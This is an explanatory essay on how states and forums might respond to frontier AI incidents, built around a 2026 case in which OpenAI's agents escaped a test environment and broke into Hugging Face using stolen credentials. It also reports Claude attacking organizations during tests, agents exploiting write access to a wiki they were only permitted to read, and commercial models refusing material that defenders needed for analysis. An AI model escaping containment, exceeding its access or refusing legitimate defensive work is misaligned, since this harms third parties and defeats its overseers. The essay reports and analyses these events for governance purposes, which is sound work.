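# Multilateral forums for responding to frontier AI incidents

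## Incidents, parties and kinds of forum

A multilateral forum for frontier AI incidents is a standing arrangement through which three or more parties jointly respond to serious failures and misuse of the most capable AI systems. A frontier AI incident is an event in which such a system malfunctions, acts without authorization, or is stolen or misused, causing or nearly causing serious harm. States have run comparable arrangements for nuclear accidents, air crashes and disease outbreaks for decades, but those for AI are mostly still proposals. The proposals stem from a concern that when harm crosses a border, the company that built the system, the government with authority over that company and the people harmed may each hold part of the evidence and have reasons to doubt what the others tell them.

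### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps using software tools, in what OpenAI intended to be a closed test environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report, which was published in August on the same day as METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

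| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has attacked it. It does not know which model drove the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach touched OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own network. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face. |
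| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, concludes that its agents were the likely source, and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models drove the incident. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups, publish theirs. |

On 16 July Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions from the attack and knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had gone to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists, but it could not tell whether the model behind the agents was a commercial one that someone had tricked or a freely downloadable one. Although the agents were OpenAI's, the company did not learn that they had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish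 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI and Hugging Face appear to have connected the two halves of the incident only when they compared notes. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI was examining.

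That exchange depended on goodwill. OpenAI asked, Hugging Face answered, and OpenAI went public a day later. No government had accused another of anything, yet the known facts still changed. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement to add that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

### Developer, home state and affected state

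The developer is the company or laboratory that trained the system, here OpenAI. Its home state is the state with legal authority over it, here the United States. Hugging Face is the affected organization. An affected state is one whose territory, people or systems the incident harmed or put at risk. Those states are hard to identify for the Hugging Face breach.

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another American developer, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. In October it was still trying to find out whether the breaches had affected any organization based in the EU, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* treated the matter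 as settled, naming Hugging Face as a case in which a model had left testing and affected the EU market. The official believed this brought the model under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Some legal experts hold that the act does not cover models still under test.

An earlier incident is a clearer example of a developer in one state and a victim in another. The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly accessed a wiki used by German software developers in May 2026. The agents had permission to read the wiki, but they found a way to write to it as well and posted about 18,000 messages.

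An uninvolved party is a state, institution or expert group that neither caused nor suffered the incident and has no direct stake in the finding. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Commission built none of these models and ran none of the breached systems, but it can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, so it has a stake in an inquiry's findings. The home state also might not accept the Commission's conclusions. Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though its spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Such proceedings could raise tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. METR and Redwood Research come closer to the definition, though they worked at OpenAI's invitation and on its premises.

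### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who call for "better communication" about AI incidents can mean quite different things. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face breach, distinguishes three activities by their timing, direction and purpose.

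- Information sharing goes on all the time and in all directions, among developers, researchers and governments. Its purpose is to learn about risks before anything happens. It is usually voluntary, and it dries up when participants fear that what they share will bring a penalty or help a competitor.
- Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets a set threshold. It usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
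- Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering. It happens in real time, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead it, with outside help as needed.

The July 2026 incidents involved response, sharing and reporting. The exchange over credentials was response. The August reports were sharing, since they were written partly so that other companies could learn from them. The reporting was to the European Commission. On 31 July a Commission official told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). If that covers the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own dates suggest it had about a day to tell the Commission about its part, between the finding on 20 July and the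 announcement on 21 July.

The Frontier Model Forum wants reporting duties with narrow, precise triggers and deadlines that do not require a finished analysis. Its members would bear those duties, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. But its warning that a duty to report does not create a capacity to respond fits the July dates well. OpenAI did not know before 20 July that it had anything to report, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have produced nothing from it in that first week, when only the victim could have given a warning.

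A forum of several states would also have to give two parties who distrust each other a way to arrive at the same facts. Nothing in the scheme does this. Sharing presupposes trust, reports go up to a single authority, and response is largely the developer's responsibility.

### Channels, forums, conferences and tribunals

The available arrangements differ in how much they can do. The most limited is the bilateral channel, a standing line of communication between two governments, such as the one the United States and China have agreed on for AI. (The Commission official used "bilaterally" to mean between a company and a regulator.) One government can use the channel to tell the other that an explosion was an accident, but the other has to decide on its own whether to believe it.

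Diplomats class such hotlines as confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make states more predictable to one another. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that proposed several for AI, including crisis hotlines and incident sharing. It notes that negotiations with fewer parties take less time and money, which counts against large forums. It also points out that most developers of frontier models are not governments, so a measure between states alone would leave out the people who know the system. OpenAI co-hosted the workshop and Hugging Face staff helped write the paper, but three years later OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face about the breach was a customer's inquiry.

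A multilateral forum has three or more parties and is set up before an incident occurs. It centers on a convening body that calls the parties together, sets the procedure and keeps the record. Because none of the parties wrote this record, it gives them something to work from besides their own accounts. The drawback is that there are more people to consult when hours may matter.

A non-arbitration conference is a meeting about a particular incident where the parties may exchange facts and make recommendations, but which issues no binding ruling. The term is descriptive, not official. A standing forum might hold such conferences, or states might call one for a single event. A conference can go further than an exchange of messages because participants can question one another and sign a joint statement, though it cannot make anyone accept that statement.

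In arbitration, a tribunal settles the dispute, and the parties agree in advance to accept its award as binding. That is a lot for a state to promise before it knows the facts, especially if they might involve its own intelligence services. Arbitration also addresses legal responsibility, which the other arrangements can leave aside. Legal responsibility is separate from attribution, which means finding out who or what caused an incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face had largely settled the attribution by 21 July, but in December the Commission was still considering whether the law had been broken.

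Companies can also use mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach their own agreement. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an essay on the Hugging Face breach by JAMS, a firm that sells dispute resolution, recommends joint technical sessions where neutral experts help both sides reach a shared account without making trade secrets public. The essay argues against relying on lawsuits because the party best able to explain what happened will describe its own conduct in the most favorable light, even when acting in good faith. The same is true of governments. JAMS concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, mandatory reporting or the rights of people who are not part of the mediation, and that when the public needs an authoritative finding, it has to come from a court, a regulator or an independent investigation. Anyone proposing a conference without rulings has to answer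 the same objection, that the parties may agree on an account that suits them and everyone else will learn nothing.

### A constructed case

The Hugging Face breach was an easy case diplomatically, and a harder one has to be hypothetical. Suppose a company in state A runs one of its models on servers in state D. The model disables hospital systems in states B and C, and B suspects that A's government ordered the attack.

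Here A is the home state, and B and C are affected states. D is neither, but it is still involved because the attack came from machines on its soil, and others may blame it for that. D's government may also be the only one able to cut power to the servers. The company has the model's logs, and B and C have the records of what happened inside their hospitals.

In July the answer came from comparing two sets of records. B has good reason not to try that, because sending its records to A would show a suspected attacker what B had detected and, by omission, what it had missed. If A gave no order, the best evidence of that is in the files of a company under A's authority, and B will not take those files on trust. A direct line between the two capitals is useful because it lets A deny the charge quickly, but it leaves out C, which has patients at risk, and D, which has the servers.

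The parties then need four things:

- Warning. C may not realize that its failure and B's are the same event, and hospitals in other countries may be next.
- Containment. The company or D has to stop the model, and whoever does so has to keep the logs, or the evidence goes with it.
- An agreed account. A and B need a set of facts that both accept, above all on whether anyone gave an order. They can have that without settling who pays. It is not easy even among friends: OpenAI said in July that its agents were after the solutions to their test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.
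- Lessons. Hospitals and developers that had no part in the event need to know what to change. Hugging Face had one to pass on within days: the commercial models it first tried for analyzing the attack refused the material, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, and it had to run an open model on its own machines.

Warning others and containing an incident take hours, but a full account of what happened takes longer. In the Hugging Face case, the full reports appeared six weeks after the break-in, even though the two companies were helping each other.

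## Bilateral channels between states

In the constructed case, state A used a direct line between the two capitals to quickly deny that it had ordered the attack. Governments have kept such lines since the Cold War, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI. Anyone who proposes a larger forum has to explain why a direct line would not be enough.

### The path of a warning

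Suppose an American company's agents get into the network of a Chinese power company without anyone having told them to. Before Beijing can hear of it from Washington and respond, several people have to act in turn:

1. The company notices and tells an American official.
2. Someone in the US government decides that China should know.
3. An operator sends the message.
4. Technical staff in China read it and work out what it means.
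5. China answers.

At present, an AI company might never tell an official about an incident. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some US states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator about them.

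China's government has far more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the planning commission and other agencies. Many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private research institutes, which have no right to demand a developer's internal logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic reporting systems before they could agree on when to notify each other.

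An official who has the report still has to decide whether to pass it on, and neither government has published a threshold for doing so. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on cases that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Triolo's trigger would have covered the July breach, but Chan's probably would not have, since nobody has reported damage on that scale. Officials would receive more notices under a low threshold and eventually pay less attention to each one, but under a high threshold they might not be notified until after the harm.

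Officials also have reasons to keep quiet wherever the threshold lies. By sending the notice, they would admit that an American system is inside a Chinese power company and give China some idea of how much Washington can see. The notice might also be wrong.

The Defense Telephone Link between the U.S. and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice before a call, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The whole attack on Hugging Face took only three days. They also object that the existing lines lack people who understand AI. A duty officer can pass on a notice without being able to judge whether it describes a nuisance or an emergency, and the two governments have no common definitions to guide that judgment. Elmgren and Koh suggest a standard form,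 which the two sides could build from existing schemes for classifying AI incidents.

China may then decline to answer, or it may answer but not believe the notice, because an attacker would also claim that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. A notice would be more convincing if it included details that China could check against its own logs, such as the addresses the agents used or the passwords they took. OpenAI and Hugging Face used such details to connect the two halves of their incident. Between rivals, sharing them would also reveal a good deal about the sender's systems.

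### The US–China channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that China and the United States would set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably begin within four to eight weeks.

About four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and placed it within the two countries' existing trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. He told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks,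 including rogue agents and non-state actors. In the same interview, summarized in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management. Holding the company responsible could make notification easier, since a government could then report an incident without admitting fault itself.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week but did not reach a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Each government instead published its own account. China said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue. The White House fact sheet of 25 September had similar terms but used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that wording. The White House also said the dialogue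 would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Neither side has publicly explained what a user of the channel would need to know. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments on the plan to the news agency AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also set no deadline for a reply.

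Some Chinese commentary describes the disagreements in more detail. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted blog commentary and so not strong evidence, identifies the main dispute as who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on a conversation with someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side. It lists the unsettled questions as which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy, and the American statements contain nothing similar.

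Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a summary of the official text by the Azerbaijani agency Report, he said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

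The words "its own models" make the home state responsible for sending notices, which is reasonable because it can get the developer's records. But in July the victim knew of the attack first, without knowing whose model was responsible. A Chinese hospital in the same position would want its government to ask Washington whether the model was American. Bessent's description does not provide for such a question, although the operators might allow it in practice. It is also unclear who should send a notice when a criminal in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented American servers.

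Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these accounts mentions progress on the incident channel.

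The dialogue was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave its date as 27 November, and three days before that Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear from public reporting whether officials met on the 27th and, if they did, what they agreed. The two governments have announced only that they intend to build a channel, though they may have settled operators and thresholds in private, as governments often do with crisis lines.

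### The IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh's recommendations, written between the Beijing summit and the September agreement, fill in much of what the two governments left open. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. They propose a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts. Regular use outside emergencies would keep it working, and formal recognition by both governments would help it outlast the people who set it up.

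Elmgren and Koh would put civilians in charge because they expect military institutions to be more exposed to political shocks. The US State Department could lead for the American side, since it already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, would supply the technical knowledge. Delo puts that office's budget at only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. For the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh suggest either the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), or the CAC in the lead.

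Elmgren and Koh also want only two parties, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small number of parties lowers coordination costs and keeps out competing political agendas. If these two countries are home to most of the systems capable of causing a serious incident, a channel between them covers most of the possible senders, and a third member adds far less than the second did. Each extra member also has to accept the definition of an incident and can refuse to join until it wins an unrelated concession. Elmgren and Koh say China has sought concessions before in return for joining bilateral mechanisms. Their safeguard is that both governments see roughly equal risk and so want the channel for its own sake, a condition that is easier to meet with two governments than with twenty.

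Secrecy also matters, because a government that reports a flaw in one of its companies' models tells every recipient where the flaw is. It might accept that with a single rival that has similar secrets to lose, but probably not with many states at once. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

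A modest bilateral channel set up next year may prevent more harm than a well-designed forum that takes a decade to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries can allow. Starting with two countries does not rule out adding others later, and Elmgren and Koh leave room for this. Agreements on incidents at sea offer a precedent. The Soviet Union first made one with the United States and later signed similar ones with Britain and several other countries.

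The design's weak point is that the channel would not be used for attribution. Clearly hostile acts by a state would also be handled elsewhere. These exclusions would stop the two sides from filling the channel with accusations. But in the constructed case, B suspects A's government without knowing, and wants to find out whether anyone gave an order. Because the design excludes only clearly hostile acts, this case would still go through the channel. B would then get technical facts from the government it suspects and have to draw its own conclusion.

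A later IAPS proposal is more ambitious. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- establishing procedures for notification;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

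A coordinating group would sit above subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity staff. Including industry addresses the complaint that measures between states leave out the people who know the systems. The review is also new. After an emergency, it would let the two governments examine what had happened, whereas the earlier proposal provided only for exchanging technical facts.

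Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defense channels, with some adaptation. Huxiu retells a CNN report of an event of the kind these channels may have to handle. During the conflict with Iran in the spring of 2026, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear-weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is true, China was nearly the affected state in an incident that it had no means of detecting and could have learned of only through a very frank notice from Washington.

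### The record of earlier channels

The oldest of these lines connects Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to establish a direct link. The link used teleprinters because written text leaves less room for mistranslation than a phone call and gives the reader time to think. The memorandum's annex specified the equipment and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. The published US–China statements do not include this level of technical detail.

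A bulldozer near Copenhagen once cut the cable that carried the Washington–Moscow hotline, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. These were equipment failures that engineers could fix. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite links.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked as its designers had hoped in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviet government could see American planes heading for a war zone, and it had the explanation before it needed to react. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were and what their orders were, while a president reporting a runaway AI system might not know where it was running or what it would do next.

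The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of one another, barred them from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, and had the two navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés. It also required a yearly review, at which naval officers from both countries went over the past year's incidents. These meetings continued through the early 1980s, when relations were otherwise very bad.

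Those reviews have probably lasted in large part because the people in the room were responsible for the ships and understood how such accidents happen, and because neither navy wanted to lose sailors to a reckless maneuver. Some of this could carry over to AI, and Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement on autonomous systems. But a government does not command an AI laboratory the way it commands a fleet, so an official who promises that an incident will not happen again is relying on a company to keep that promise.

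The United States and China have their own maritime arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, on which Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue. It provides for regular meetings on safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contains no rules of conduct for ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has practical or strategic value for both. The maritime meetings have continued, with interruptions, for more than 25 years. They are also easy to cancel, as China did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024.

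China has not taken US calls during several past crises. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers. China declined, and its defense ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

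Refusing a call can be a way of showing anger. It may also reflect a leadership that has not yet agreed on its position and does not want an official to commit it by speaking. Nothing in these cases suggests that the equipment had failed, and better equipment would not help with either cause. The 48 hours' notice on the Defense Telephone Link is a separate, procedural problem, and the two militaries could shorten the notice period if they wished.

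Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian hosts, routine use and a narrow subject would make refusal less likely. All three seem worth having, and the naval reviews offer some evidence for routine use. But the host the two governments have chosen is a worry. The first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, under the two officials who lead them, and UDN reported that preparations for the November round were also going through the trade talks. This arrangement brings in senior people with access to both leaders, but it also puts AI incidents next to tariffs and chip controls, where either side will be tempted to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met three days later, so that dispute did not stop contact, but nobody has yet tried to report an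 AI incident during one.

### What two parties leave out

Even a reliable US–China channel would connect only two countries. After the Hugging Face breach, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. As Bessent described the channel, the United States might notify China of such an incident, but the channel would not require either country to tell Australia. Australia is an American ally and can contact the United States directly. A country without that connection would need its own channel to every state with a frontier developer, and those states would have little obligation to respond.

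Third states can still receive information secondhand. In 1967, Johnson sent Moscow a message about the *Liberty* and asked it to inform the proper parties. The Soviet leadership chose to pass the message on to Egypt, which was at war and might have mistaken the US aircraft sent to the ship for an attack. In the constructed case, C would depend on the same kind of favor while patients were at risk, and it would have no right to ask questions.

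Two governments also cannot produce an independent account of an incident between them. After the 2001 collision, the United States blamed the Chinese pilot for flying too close, and China blamed the American plane for turning into him. China had the damaged aircraft, and the United States had its crew's testimony once China released them after 11 days. They discussed the collision in Guam that September, under the maritime agreement, but never agreed on who had caused it. Godek and Elmgren's post-incident review would bring in more technical knowledge than those delegations had, but the two governments would still supply the evidence and write the findings.

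## What an uninvolved party can add

In the hypothetical case, A can deny within minutes that it ordered the attack on B's hospitals, but the denial is almost worthless as evidence because a guilty government would say the same.

### Weighing a denial and an examination

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts a number on this. Suppose B begins by thinking there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. B should then ask how often it would see the new evidence after a deliberate attack, and how often after an accident:

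new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence after a deliberate attack ÷ chance of the evidence after an accident)

B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is guilty. Guilty and innocent governments both deny, so a denial leaves B's estimate at 30%. Even if one guilty government in twenty confessed, a denial would lower the estimate only to 29%.

A statement carries more information when making it would hurt a guilty speaker more than an innocent one. Suppose A offers to open the company's logs to outsiders, and that 80% of innocent governments would do this but only 30% of guilty ones. If B initially thought A was 30% likely to be guilty, the offer would lower that to 14%. A refusal would raise it to 60%, even if A were innocent and refused only to protect its intelligence methods.

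Suppose outsiders examine the evidence and report "accident" in 90% of accidents and, because a skilled attacker sometimes fools them, in 20% of deliberate attacks. Out of 1,000 such cases, 700 would be accidents and 300 would be attacks. The examiners would report an accident in 690 cases, 60 of which would actually be attacks, so a report of an accident would lower B's estimate of the probability of an attack to about 9%. They would report an attack in 310 cases and be right in about 240, so a report of an attack would raise B's estimate to about 77%.

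These figures are illustrative, because examiners of AI incidents have too short a record for anyone to estimate their error rates. The table varies the figures, but B starts from 30% each time.

| Examiner | Reports "accident" after an accident | Reports "accident" after an attack | B's suspicion after "accident" | B's suspicion after "deliberate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 20% | 9% | 77% |
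| Fair | 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Poor | 70% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Useless | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Friend of A | 99% | 80% | 26% | 90% |
| Friend of B | 70% | 5% | 3% | 58% |

The useless examiner is no better than a denial, but even an examination that provides some information can fail to change B's decision. Suppose B will call off its retaliation only if the chance of a deliberate attack falls below 15%. Only the good examiner and the friend of B can lower it that far. If an examiner recognizes 90% of accidents, its report of an accident is enough only if it wrongly clears no more than about 37% of attacks.

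B may also doubt the examiner's honesty. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A has bribed the good examiner to report an accident whatever the evidence, a report of an accident lowers B's estimate that the incident was deliberate only to 16%, and B still retaliates. A report of a deliberate attack remains as convincing as before, because a bribed examiner would never issue one.

A government's conclusion also depends on what it believed before the report. If B had been 70% sure of an attack, a good examiner's report of an accident would lower that to 34%. If C had been 10% sure, the same report would lower that to about 2%. The report would bring the two governments closer together, but they would still disagree.

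A takes a risk by agreeing to an examination. Even if A is innocent, there is a 10% chance that a good examiner will wrongly report an attack, and other governments would take that report more seriously than they took B's suspicion.

### When a go-between helps

Political scientists and economists have modeled what a mediator can do between two hostile governments. Their results are less favorable to neutral mediators than one might expect.

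*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a government that holds something its opponent wants and does not know whether the opponent will fight for it. A mediator has some information about this, which may be wrong, and can report it honestly or lie. The government then makes an offer, and the opponent either accepts it or fights. A bigger offer makes war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always warn that the opponent is ready to fight. The government knows this and ignores the warning. It can believe the same warning from a mediator who also wants it to keep what it has, because that mediator would say the opponent was bluffing if it thought so. This bias toward the government has to be moderate, because a fanatical supporter would urge the government to stand firm even when the danger was real.

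Kydd compares two warnings that he takes to have been true. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd attributes the different responses to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes that others doubt the invasion threat mattered.

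A body set up to keep AI incidents from turning into wars would be similarly tempted to report an accident, because that report calms B whether or not it is true. Kydd's mediator can offer only its word, but examiners of an AI incident can also give B details to compare with its own logs. The more B can check for itself, the less it has to rely on the examiners' word. B would still have only their word for anything they have seen but may not show, such as A's intelligence files, which is where any order to cause the incident would be.

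Some of his other assumptions fit AI incidents better than others. He assumes that the mediator has its own information, which a forum would have only if somebody let it examine the evidence. He also assumes that the mediator prefers a deal to a breakdown, which is a safe assumption for almost any body that governments would create. His model concerns how willing a government is to fight, whereas B mainly wants to know about something that has already happened.

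*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) drops the assumption that the mediator already knows something. In its example, two countries dispute something worth 1. War would reduce country 1's payoff by 0.1 and country 2's by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. If country 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war, country 2 will accept a demand of 0.5 in either case, but will accept a demand of 0.9 only if war would reduce its payoff by 0.5. If country 2 refuses, country 1 expects 0.3 from the war. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.6 on average, compared with a certain 0.5 from the smaller one, so country 1 makes the larger demand and accepts a 50% risk of war.

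If country 2 could convincingly say which case it was in, there would be no war. But when war would be very damaging to it, country 2 gets 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by lying, so it lies. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the answer on. It could safely be honest with a mediator whom country 1 does not believe, but that would achieve nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of crises, a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides cannot get them to any outcome they could not have reached by talking directly. This is true whatever the mediator wants and however many rounds of private meetings it holds.

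The proof assumes that the mediator cannot check what it hears or reward or punish anyone, and that either side can always choose to fight instead of settling. It also assumes that the hidden facts concern each side's own costs or resolve. Fey and Ramsay say their result does not cover fact-finding, such as establishing how much oil lies under a disputed territory. Whether someone in A's government gave an order is more like the question about oil than a question about resolve, because orders usually leave records or witnesses. How hard B is prepared to hit back is a matter of resolve, and no outsider can look it up. A forum that only carries messages between A and B would therefore probably add little to a direct line. To add something, it needs people who can obtain and examine evidence.

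In the model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), the best mediator prevents exactly as many wars as an arbitrator, even though a mediator can only recommend a settlement and an arbitrator can enforce one. The model assumes that each side is either strong or weak, and that only it knows which. War destroys part of the value in dispute, but a strong side fighting a weak one still expects to get more than half of the original value.

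Suppose war destroys 20% of the value in dispute, a strong side wins 80% of what remains against a weak one, and half of all sides are strong. Under the formulas, war then breaks out in about 14% of disputes with either the arbitrator or the mediator. If the two sides instead honestly announce their strength to each other, it breaks out in at least about 21%.

The mediator does this by hearing each side privately and keeping what it learns secret. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator usually proposes a split of 64 to 36, but about three times in ten it proposes equal shares, as it also does for some pairs of strong sides. A strong side offered equal shares therefore cannot tell which kind of opponent it has, and on average would gain nothing by fighting. This lets a weak side admit its weakness without always getting the smaller share. The mediator also has to withdraw from more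 than half of the disputes in which both sides claim to be strong, or every weak side would bluff.

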